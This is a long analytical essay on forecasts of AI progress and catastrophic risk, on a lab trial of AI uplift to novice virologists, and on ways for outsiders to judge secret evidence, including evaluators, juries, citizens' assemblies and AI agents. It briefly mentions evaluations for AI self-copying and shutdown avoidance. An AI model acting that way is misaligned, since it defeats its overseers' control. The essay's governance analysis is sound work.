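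Averaging the experts' forecast of 2030 with the public's 2037 gives 2033 or 2034, which is more accurate than the experts' forecast only if the milestone arrives in 2032 or later. Taking one median of everybody on the panel would give an answer close to 2037, because the public outnumbers the experts by more than four to one. Adding superforecasters to the experts would move the estimate earlier, to about 2029.

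The public has also been slower to change its mind. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, the panel rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the mean rose by 0.39 for superforecasters, 0.20 for experts and 0.07 for the public. The superforecasters, who were more sceptical about AI than the experts in 2022, now expect AI to complete eight-hour tasks sooner than the experts do. This looks like a response to having been wrong, though changing their minds quickly helps only if they are moving in the right direction.

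The institute's summary of the tournament gives no accuracy figure for a median that includes the public sample. The nearest test uses AI forecasting programs. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares teams of these programs with ten professional human forecasters, and a score of zero means a tie. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best programs scored −0.26, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A team of all 274 programs scored −12.08, slightly worse than the program team's −11.3 two years earlier. Many of the programs probably rely on the same few language models, so their errors may overlap more than people's do. Still, there were enough weaker programs to cancel the gain from the stronger ones, as in Goldstein and colleagues' model of large crowds.

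On ForecastBench, the institute's continuing test of forecasts, the public scored 62.8 on average, superforecasters 68.9 and the best specialised AI system 68.8, according to a Tim Harford column that Al Bayan published in Arabic in September 2026. An organiser who wants another forecast of an ordinary event can therefore usually get a better one from an AI system than from an untrained person. Untrained people would have to be invited for other reasons, such as what they know from their own lives or what they value.

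### A laboratory trial with the opposite error

In the release example, uplift to novices matters more than test scores, and on that question the forecasters expected too much of AI.

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran an eight-week trial in the summer of 2025 in which 153 novices tried three basic tasks involved in rebuilding a virus: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus in cells. It randomly assigned some novices to use only the internet and the rest to use the internet and several AI models, some with their biological safeguards removed. Before the results came in, 77 people forecast the share of each group that would complete all three tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues compared the median forecasts with the results in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*

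| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The 30 biosecurity experts ranked between the other two groups in forecast accuracy. The virologists knew the most about laboratory work but made the worst forecasts, perhaps because experienced people forget how hard the work is for beginners. The groups were small, so the differences between them could be due to chance, although the ranking stayed the same in more than three quarters of Parry and colleagues' random resamplings.

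The trial was also small. Its percentages fit five successes among 76 people without AI and four among 77 with it. If AI had raised the true success rate to 10 percent, a group of 77 would still have had four or fewer successes about one time in ten. If the true rate had been 40 percent, as the median virologist expected, a group that size would almost never have had so few.

The trial shows that whether a group overestimates or underestimates AI depends on the question. Forecasters who underestimated AI on examinations and programming tests overestimated it in laboratory work. Nobody asked the public for a forecast. The public usually expects less of AI, so its forecast might have been more accurate than the virologists', but that would have been little evidence that the public understood laboratory work.

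The results also affected forecasts of harm. Beforehand, the median forecaster had put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3 percent. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after learning the results and seeing one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them, and the median fell to 0.2 percent. Estimates under various assumptions about future trials also became noticeably more alike, although people can converge by following one another as well as by learning from the same result.

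### Disagreement about catastrophe

The 2022 tournament also asked about human extinction and about catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Nobody can score these forecasts yet. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent and of extinction at 6 percent. The median superforecaster put them at 9 percent and 1 percent. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

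The institute compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 answered near-term questions with their estimates of long-run risk, up to 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, so the comparison didn't show which group to believe. Participants who were best at predicting the other participants' answers did give lower estimates of risk, but that skill is weak evidence of knowing whether humanity will survive.

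Self-selection may also have skewed the expert sample, as in the Delphi study. Readers of the announcement pointed out that experts were more likely than superforecasters to have dropped out (51 percent versus 19 percent) and to have attended an effective altruism meetup (42 percent versus 9 percent).

The tournament changed few minds, even among the most active participants, although it offered money for persuading others. Some participants blamed the format. One wrote that his team had about a dozen members, mostly anonymous, and that comments on his forecasts often took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten the details. Another thought written threads were unsuited to such complicated subjects and had wanted to set up calls.

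In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with a smaller group and a more intensive format that included video calls. Eleven participants were sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters and two specialists. The other eleven were worried specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and by others in effective altruism. Both groups forecast the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the median worried participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

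Their estimates barely moved, with the worried group's median falling from 25 to 20 percent and the sceptics' rising from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Some of that movement came from outside the discussions, as three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

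Participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. On average, the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

The institute explains that such gains are small because people would already disagree less if a single question were likely to settle a large disagreement. In its example, a worried participant estimates the risk at 25 percent and thinks a certain development has a 20 percent chance of happening. She would lower her estimate to 6.2 percent if it happened and raise it to 29.7 percent if it didn't. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, these estimates average 25 percent, so she has no reason to change her estimate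 until she learns whether the development happened.

The sceptics and the worried group agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. Both saw about a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics also saw a 30 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or widespread misery within the next thousand years, compared with 40 percent for the worried group. But the sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument, while the worried group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. The worried group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

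The combined estimate of a group split like this depends heavily on the averaging method and on who is included. If everyone held their own side's median view, the mean of the 22 estimates would be about 10 percent, and the geometric mean, which averages the estimates on a logarithmic scale, would be about 1.5 percent. The median would also be about 10 percent, but adding one sceptic would lower it to 0.12 percent, and adding one worried specialist would raise it to 20 percent.

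### Epidemics and major accidents

Forecasts of biological risk address a narrower question, closer to the release example. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3 percent for 2028, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

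By the experts' own figures, the risk had therefore risen to about 1.5 percent. Yet the forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed later that year still gave a median of 0.3 percent for a similar event. They were a different group answering a slightly different question, but they may also have thought passing the test meant less than the earlier experts had assumed. Active Site's trial suggests it did mean less, at least for the models of mid-2025.

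The estimates also depended heavily on precautions. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. With stronger safeguards against model misuse and mandatory screening of DNA orders, the estimate fell to 0.4 percent.

The panel forecast harm from AI more broadly in May and June 2026, just before the attack on Hugging Face. It was asked whether AI would cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median superforecaster put the chance at 70 percent, the median expert at 62 percent and the public at 35 percent. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found the reverse in 2023, when voters rated most harms as more likely than AI researchers did. The two surveys asked different questions of different people,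 so neither supports a general claim that the public is more or less alarmed than the experts.

The public's lower estimate in 2026 may be due to its expecting slower AI progress. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10 percent if it is rapid. Suppose an expert and a member of the public both accept those figures, and ignore any speed in between. If the expert thinks rapid progress has a 25 percent chance, her overall estimate is 4 percent. If the member of the public gives it only a 5 percent chance, his is 2.4 percent. If her view of progress is the better one, he has underestimated the risk even though they agree on how dangerous each speed would be.

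It is also unclear which of the public's estimates an organiser should use. In a survey that accompanied the 2022 tournament, the public's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than in percentages. A change of that size would turn 5 percent into 1 in 20 million. A staff member at the institute expected the wording to affect tournament participants less, but experts and superforecasters had not taken the same test.

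The public's record on AI tests is therefore a reason to leave its unbriefed forecasts out of an average on that subject. It is much weaker evidence about whether the public misjudges harm, because no group has a forecasting record on harm that justifies much trust. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030.

### How the groups rate AI's overall effect

In the spring survey, 57.5 percent of experts and 69.8 percent of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42 percent of the public. More than half of the experts, but only 36.9 percent of the public, thought AI would help people make difficult decisions better. About two thirds of both the experts and the public expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with half of the superforecasters.

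Whether AI's overall effect is "positive" depends partly on values, so the public could have good reasons for its answer even if it wrongly predicted the result of every AI test over the next decade.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the panel's median expert expected American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. Forecasters expected people's satisfaction with their lives to stay almost flat in either case. Someone who accepts all these figures must still weigh ten more years of life expectancy against the difference between a 2 percent and a 10 percent chance of the catastrophe described above, and the 38 scored questions don't help with that.

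## Ways for outsiders to judge restricted evidence

The experts, forecasters and members of the public in these studies worked mostly from published information, but the developer of an unreleased model holds most of the evidence about it. Several arrangements could let other people judge that evidence, or a safe version of it, without making it all public. These arrangements differ in what evidence they use, who judges it, what they produce and where errors can enter.

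### Specialists inside the company

Embedded evaluators see more than any other outsiders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed them on 12 September 2026 as one of three steps towards slowing AI development. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), an opinion article, lists the other two as shared safety standards among AI companies in democratic countries and, where possible, coordination with China. Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, and Altman did the same for OpenAI within hours. METR's team started work at Anthropic in October, and OpenAI signed its four agreements in November.

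These evaluators are specialists who can read internal records and run their own tests, so they can find things that the developer's report leaves out. Other people can then make more accurate judgments than the evidence they already share would allow, but only if the evaluators are free to tell them what they found. SecureBio, for example, needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review.

A useful statement can be very short. In the earlier example of a laboratory trial, an outsider who knew the trial's error rates needed only to learn whether the alarm had gone off. An evaluator could publish that result and the error rates while keeping the pathogen, the methods and the model's answers secret.

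Suppose the developer can block publication. Of 1,000 models, 140 raise an alarm and 860 do not. The developer blocks half of the reports of alarms, and ordinary problems such as slow legal review keep a fifth of the reassuring reports from appearing. That leaves 242 models without a published report, and nearly 10 percent of them are dangerous. An outsider who accepts at most a 1 percent chance that a model is dangerous should therefore treat silence much as she would treat an alarm. But she can do this only if she knows that a review took place. Developers could easily make this known by announcing each review when it starts, as medical researchers do when they register trials.

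Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and first digital minister, argue in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) that evaluators cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government, if the companies engage them and define the risk thresholds they apply. The thresholds also matter for accuracy, because a reader with a stricter limit learns little from "below the company's threshold". Evaluators could avoid this loss of information by reporting the underlying results, as Richard Jeffrey recommended to scientists.

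Evaluators can also miss anything outside their task. None of the work that OpenAI gave its four assessors concerns biological weapons, so outsiders would learn little about the release example even if the assessors could publish freely.

### Courts that hear secret evidence

American jurors don't need security clearances, even when a trial involves state secrets. The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 lets a judge replace a secret document with a summary, or with an admission of the facts it would prove, as long as the defendant can still defend himself about as well as he could with the original. Jurors sometimes read documents that the public in the courtroom cannot see. In Britain, Erol Incedal was accused of planning terrorism, and jurors heard much of the evidence against him in private. The first jury could not agree on that charge, and a second acquitted him in 2015.

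A panel judging an AI model could work in a similar way. A dozen randomly chosen citizens would swear secrecy, read the developer's test results with the hazardous steps removed, question the testers, and say whether the evidence showed that the model would give a novice serious help. The developer or a regulator could then publish the verdict without the evidence. No frontier developer seems to have tried this.

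Lay people can hear secret evidence in court, but it is hard to know how accurately they judge it. Outside a few cases, such as those that DNA tests later reopened, nobody can check a verdict against the truth. Jurors also mostly decide what people did and intended, which they have a lifetime of practice in judging. Few of them could tell whether a gap in a laboratory procedure would stop a novice. If the person who wrote the summary removed the crucial step because it was hazardous, the panel might not know there was anything to question.

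Secrecy also makes one-sided evidence harder to correct. The American court that authorises surveillance in national security cases usually hears only from the government. In 2016 and 2017, four of its judges each approved an application to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general reported 17 significant errors and omissions in those applications. The judges were experienced, but they relied on the same investigators for the relevant facts and had no one whose job was to look for omissions.

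British courts have a partial remedy. When the government wants to deport someone based on secret evidence, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate may read the evidence and challenge it on that person's behalf. After reading it, the advocate generally can't discuss the case with the person without permission, so an innocent explanation that only that person knows may never come up.

An AI panel would need a specialist advocate, such as a virologist, with the right to see the full test records and demand any that seemed to be missing. A ban on discussing the evidence with outsiders would hinder her less than it would an advocate with a client, because her job would be to find flaws in the tests. But she couldn't ask outside colleagues about a puzzling result. The panel members and the specialist would be two kinds of newcomer, and most of any gain in accuracy about the model's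 capabilities would probably come from the specialist.

Sworn panels also have to be small to limit the risk of leaks. If each member has a 1 percent chance of leaking something, a panel of 12 has an 11 percent chance of at least one leak and a panel of 100 has a 63 percent chance. A small panel is less likely to include someone with rare experience, so secrecy removes one of the main reasons for choosing members by lot.

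### Citizens who question expert witnesses

Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked lay people to judge a disputed technology in 1976, when Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for research that spliced genes from one species into another. Scientists disagreed publicly about the danger. The city set up a review board whose members included a nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor. After months of hearings, the board let the research go ahead with safeguards.

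Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) treats the episode as a model for AI and points out that the safeguards closely resembled those that scientists had recommended at a conference in Asilomar, California, the year before. The resemblance suggests that the board understood the scientists, but it is weaker evidence that the hearings improved the decision, since a city council that simply copied the Asilomar advice would have adopted nearly the same safeguards. The board also heard much of its evidence from scientists, so its agreement with them was not independent confirmation. In addition, both sides of the scientific dispute could describe their evidence openly, which a developer's critics cannot do for an unreleased model.

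Since 2022, companies and governments have organised many exercises in which members of the public discuss AI. The table shows some of the larger or better-known ones.

| Exercise | Who took part | What they did | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Intelligence Project and OpenAI, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans, chosen to be representative | Ranked concerns about AI in an online survey | A list of priorities |
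| Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot | Principles that Anthropic used to train a test model |
| Meta's forums on generative AI, 2023 and 2024 | More than 1,000 people each time, from several countries | Discussed chatbots in small groups | Opinions on issues such as data retention |
| Belgian citizens' panel, 2024 | 60 residents chosen by lot | Met over three weekends and heard from experts | Recommendations for European AI policy |

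The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that designs ways for the public to influence technology, used a wiki survey for its work with OpenAI. This kind of survey shows people two statements at a time, asks them to pick the one that matters more to them, and lets them add their own. While the organisers were still writing their report, Tang summed up its main message in a transcript published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, saying that nobody wanted OpenAI to adjust one system for everyone in private and that people wanted the company to be more accountable to its users.

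It is useful to know how people rank their concerns about AI, but a ranking isn't an estimate of any risk. A person may rank job losses above bioweapons because she thinks they are more likely, because she thinks they matter more, or because she has thought about them more often. The ranking doesn't separate these reasons, and no later event could show that it was wrong.

The Anthropic exercise came closest to measuring quality against an outside standard. According to Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the model trained on the public's principles gave less biased answers in some areas than one trained on the company's own. She takes this as evidence that public input can make a model better, which it is in a limited sense, since a test for bias can have right answers. But the test scored the model, not the participants, who had made no predictions about it.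 It also compared only two sets of principles, so the difference may be due more to their wording than to who proposed them.

Meta worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which developed the deliberative poll. In such a poll, a random sample answers a questionnaire, reads briefing material, talks in small moderated groups, questions experts with opposing views, and answers the same questionnaire again. This measures changes in opinion, and organisers often add factual questions to measure learning. Meta's forums asked how chatbots should behave, such as how open they should be about being AI. Someone who changes her answer after a weekend of discussion has reconsidered but hasn't become more accurate, because the question has no agreed answer. Even a better score on factual questions would mostly show that she had read the briefing.

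DemNext reports that its founder, Claudia Chwalisz, also objects that AI companies set the agenda for the exercises they run, and that some have filtered out people who know nothing about AI. Filtering may raise average competence on technical questions, but it also removes people whose experience the company's staff are least likely to share. Chwalisz's other complaint, that the results are only advisory, is more about power than accuracy.

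In *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026), Kris Rose, who worked on Meta's forums, names two more exercises under way in the United States, a civic assembly on AI in Snohomish County, Washington, and a series of panels in Utah. He writes that giving the public a regular role produces better policy. His main example is Taiwan, where trust in the government rose from 9 percent in 2014 to 70 percent in 2020, but trust can rise without the government's judgments becoming more accurate, and much else changed in Taiwan over that period.

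None of the exercises in the table measured whether participants judged AI risk accurately, though an organiser could do so without revealing anything secret. For example, before the results of Active Site's laboratory trial came in, a few hundred randomly chosen citizens could have forecast how many novices would succeed. They could have done this once with no preparation, again after a briefing, and a third time after questioning virologists and discussing the question. Comparing the three forecasts with the result, and with the forecasts of a similar group that received only the briefing, would have shown whether hearings made citizens more accurate and which part of the process helped. One trial would provide little evidence, but developers run such tests often.

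### A global assembly on the pace of AI

Landemore and Tang's essay of 23 September 2026 makes the most ambitious proposal, a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. They first argue that companies can't slow down because they can't trust competitors to do the same, and that the American and Chinese governments are in the same position towards each other.

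Landemore and Tang compare this to a stag hunt, a game theory problem named after a story by Rousseau. If all the hunters hold their positions, they will catch a stag, but any of them can leave to catch a hare, and then the others go hungry. Suppose that slowing down together is worth 10 to each company, racing is worth 6 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. A company does better to slow down if it thinks its rival is more than 60 percent likely to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing would be better whatever the rival did, so reassurance would not help.

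They conclude that the companies need a way to verify what each is doing and a witness that all of them believe. Embedded evaluators could supply some of the verification. A separate witness is meant to add credibility, which does not guarantee accuracy. If the evaluators missed a hidden training run, an assembly that relied on them would repeat the mistake, and people would be more likely to believe it. An assembly could still improve the companies' beliefs about one another by being harder to bribe or pressure, since rivals have more reason to believe a report whose authors gain nothing by distorting it.

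The proposal has a predecessor. In Fortune (2023), Landemore, Tang and Andrew Sorota called for combining online participation with assemblies chosen by lot, and cited a pilot global assembly on climate that met online in 2021. Landemore's essay of August 2026, written before Amodei's call for a slowdown, describes a process in three stages:

- AI systems interview people around the world and summarise what they want AI to do and never do, which could produce a draft within months.
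- People discuss and revise the draft in live online groups.
- Local and national assemblies consider it, and a global assembly makes the final version.

Landemore does briefly claim an advantage in accuracy for this process, writing that each slower stage adds "a wider range of minds to catch what a narrower one would miss." This is the argument about shared blind spots, and it is plausible for the everyday harms of AI, which take different forms in different countries. But participants contribute their hopes and fears, not test results, and the main question she wants the process to answer is what AI is for. They would have no evidence on the separate question of whether a particular model is too dangerous to release unless the organisers supplied it.

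Other groups have suggested ways to connect public discussion to international bodies. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) describes regional panels whose delegates would comment on scientific reports before a summit, and a network of local dialogues that follow a common framework. The panels would be better for testing accuracy, because the reports would give participants specific claims to question. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign for which Connected by Data is the interim secretariat, held workshops in September 2026 to design a toolkit for community assemblies.

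In an interview with a Japanese broadcaster, recorded in SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang also said that every check on AI must be thoroughly open so that others can verify what AI is doing. Tang compared AI tools to vehicles ranging from bicycles to rockets, and said that translation should keep speeding up and that computing power meant for systems nobody understands should go to uses known to be safe. An assembly could easily endorse that rule, but it would be harder to decide which new systems are safe to speed up, and the evidence about a frontier model may be too hazardous to open to everyone.

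In his introduction to *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (2026), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier writes that polls give only broad indications of how people would judge particular proposals for regulation. A citizens' assembly can do better because its members learn what a proposal involves before they answer. But it is much easier to learn what a regulation would do than what an unreleased model can do.

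### AI agents that speak for people

People who can't see secret evidence might have an AI agent examine it for them. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, a study from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) suggest that agents could speak for people on technical subjects that require training and on policies that depend on private information. An agent would interview the person it represents, discuss the policy with other people's agents, and help reach a joint decision.

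The researchers began with simulated people, who accepted almost any reasonable text in 1,000 discussions about how to govern swarms of AI agents. Every discussion ended as early as the rules allowed. The researchers therefore switched to a task with real conflict, dividing a budget among four priorities. On privacy, for instance, the priorities were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and personal ownership of data.

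They measured each person's influence by the similarity between the budget she wanted and the one the group chose. Similarity is 100 minus half the sum of the absolute differences, in percentage points. If she wanted 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent and the group chose 25 percent for each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, so the similarity is 80.

In 5,947 such discussions, the simulated people got budgets closer to their own when they told their agents to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state their preferences in numbers. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later or were based on one particular model of the five. Telling an agent to argue more analytically made no significant difference.

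This is a bad sign for accuracy. The ideal weights described earlier would give more influence to people who are more often right, but the researchers assigned message length and cooperativeness at random, so the extra influence was unrelated to what anyone knew. In a real process, people who learned how these traits affect influence could exploit them, and 80 percent of the human participants were moderately or extremely worried about such manipulation.

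The human part of the study had 746 American participants, recruited online to match the population on age, gender, race and politics. Each tried three ways of producing a budget, in random order and on different topics:

| Process | What the participant did | Average satisfaction (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Discussed the budget with four AI agents playing other people | 7.6 |
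| Agent representative | Gave an interview, then an agent joined the discussion for them | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Gave an interview, then one AI system wrote the budget alone | 6.1 |

The representatives closed 68 percent of the gap between the single AI and direct discussion on a longer satisfaction questionnaire, and 82 percent on a fairness questionnaire, where the remaining difference could have been due to chance. On the ten-point scale in the table, they closed only about half of the gap. Participants generally agreed that their agents had represented them accurately, but some felt they had lost control, and one complained that the agent "was steamrolled."

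Direct discussion changed people's own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points, compared with 13.9 for discussion through representatives. The difference is small, but it shows a drawback of sending someone else, since people who aren't in the discussion have less reason to change their minds.

As Anthis and colleagues acknowledge, their participants discussed neither advanced technical subjects nor private information, the two uses that matter most here. They also had no measure of accuracy, since there is no correct way to split a budget between four privacy measures. No participant discussed anything with other humans. Models may also sometimes refuse to discuss the subject of the release example, since the researchers had to drop 53 of 6,000 simulated discussions when the models refused to talk about biological research.

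Shared errors would also be a severe problem in an arrangement with secret evidence. In the human experiment, every agent ran on the same Google model, and so did the system that drafted the budgets. A thousand such agents would probably misread a developer's test results in the same places, however different the people they represented. Anthis and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents with assigned political positions drifted towards their model's own views during a debate. Using models from several companies would help, but each company would then need to trust its rivals' models with its secrets.

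People could still add something if the agents asked them the right questions. A nurse's agent might report that nobody at her clinic checks AI summaries, if that came up in her interview. But it probably wouldn't come up in a brief interview about her opinions, and she would not be in the discussion to mention it when it became relevant. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's essay series *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels object more broadly to simulations that replace citizens' participation with an algorithm's version of it.

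### Who chooses the witnesses

In all these arrangements except embedded evaluators, someone decides what the judges hear, so all the judges miss whatever that person leaves out.

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026), for example, proposes a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 randomly selected Americans serving two-year terms. The council would choose three documents, each setting out the values an AI model should follow, and companies that wanted federal contracts would have to train their models on one of them. AI experts from government and industry would compile the material for a three-month briefing, and the American testing institute would probably do much of the compiling and checking. The institute would also analyse the candidate documents and recommend changes when AI capabilities advanced.

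Three months is far more preparation than most mini-publics get, but a risk that both industry and the institute underestimate would still be missing from the briefing, the analysis of the candidates and the later reviews. Members of the public could submit a candidate document with 100,000 signatures. This would give the council another option, but not another source of evidence about how that option would work.

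Organisers often invite equal numbers of witnesses from each side. That works well when specialists are evenly divided, but if 19 of 20 agree, it makes a lone dissenter seem to represent half the field. Drawing witnesses by lot from a list of qualified specialists avoids this distortion but can leave out a minority view entirely. If 8 of 20 specialists think a model is dangerous, a random draw of four misses all of them about one time in ten, and if only one does, the draw misses that specialist four times in five. A better method would be to ask all 20 for their view and main reason, give the panel the totals, and make sure it hears the best argument on each side. The panel could also call its own witnesses, although it can't ask for a specialist in a danger that nobody has mentioned to it.

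Another remedy is to use several small panels with separate organisers. Suppose a briefing leads a panel to the right answer 80 percent of the time, whether the panel has 100 members or 300. The majority verdict of three panels of 100, each with its own organiser and witnesses, would then be right about 90 percent of the time if the organisers' mistakes were unrelated. If all three organisers relied on the developer's risk report, the figure would fall back towards 80 percent. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, a blog post about the political effects of advanced AI, proposes parallel citizen juries of this kind and an open record of every hearing.

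An open record lets people outside the panel notice what the witnesses left out, but it can't include hazardous biological detail. For that evidence, the organisers could give the full record to a second group of cleared specialists who had no part in choosing the witnesses. They could ask this group to state publicly whether the panel's summary left out anything that could change the verdict.

When an AI system writes the summary, it can also introduce its own leanings. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 frontier models with survey answers from 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's, and some models' answers were more secular or more individualist than any country's. She suggests having several models debate one another, so that there is a record of their disagreements that others can check, but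 adds that a few companies would still control all of them. People can compare a summary of public comments with the comments themselves, but someone with access to the originals would have to check a summary of secret test results for them.
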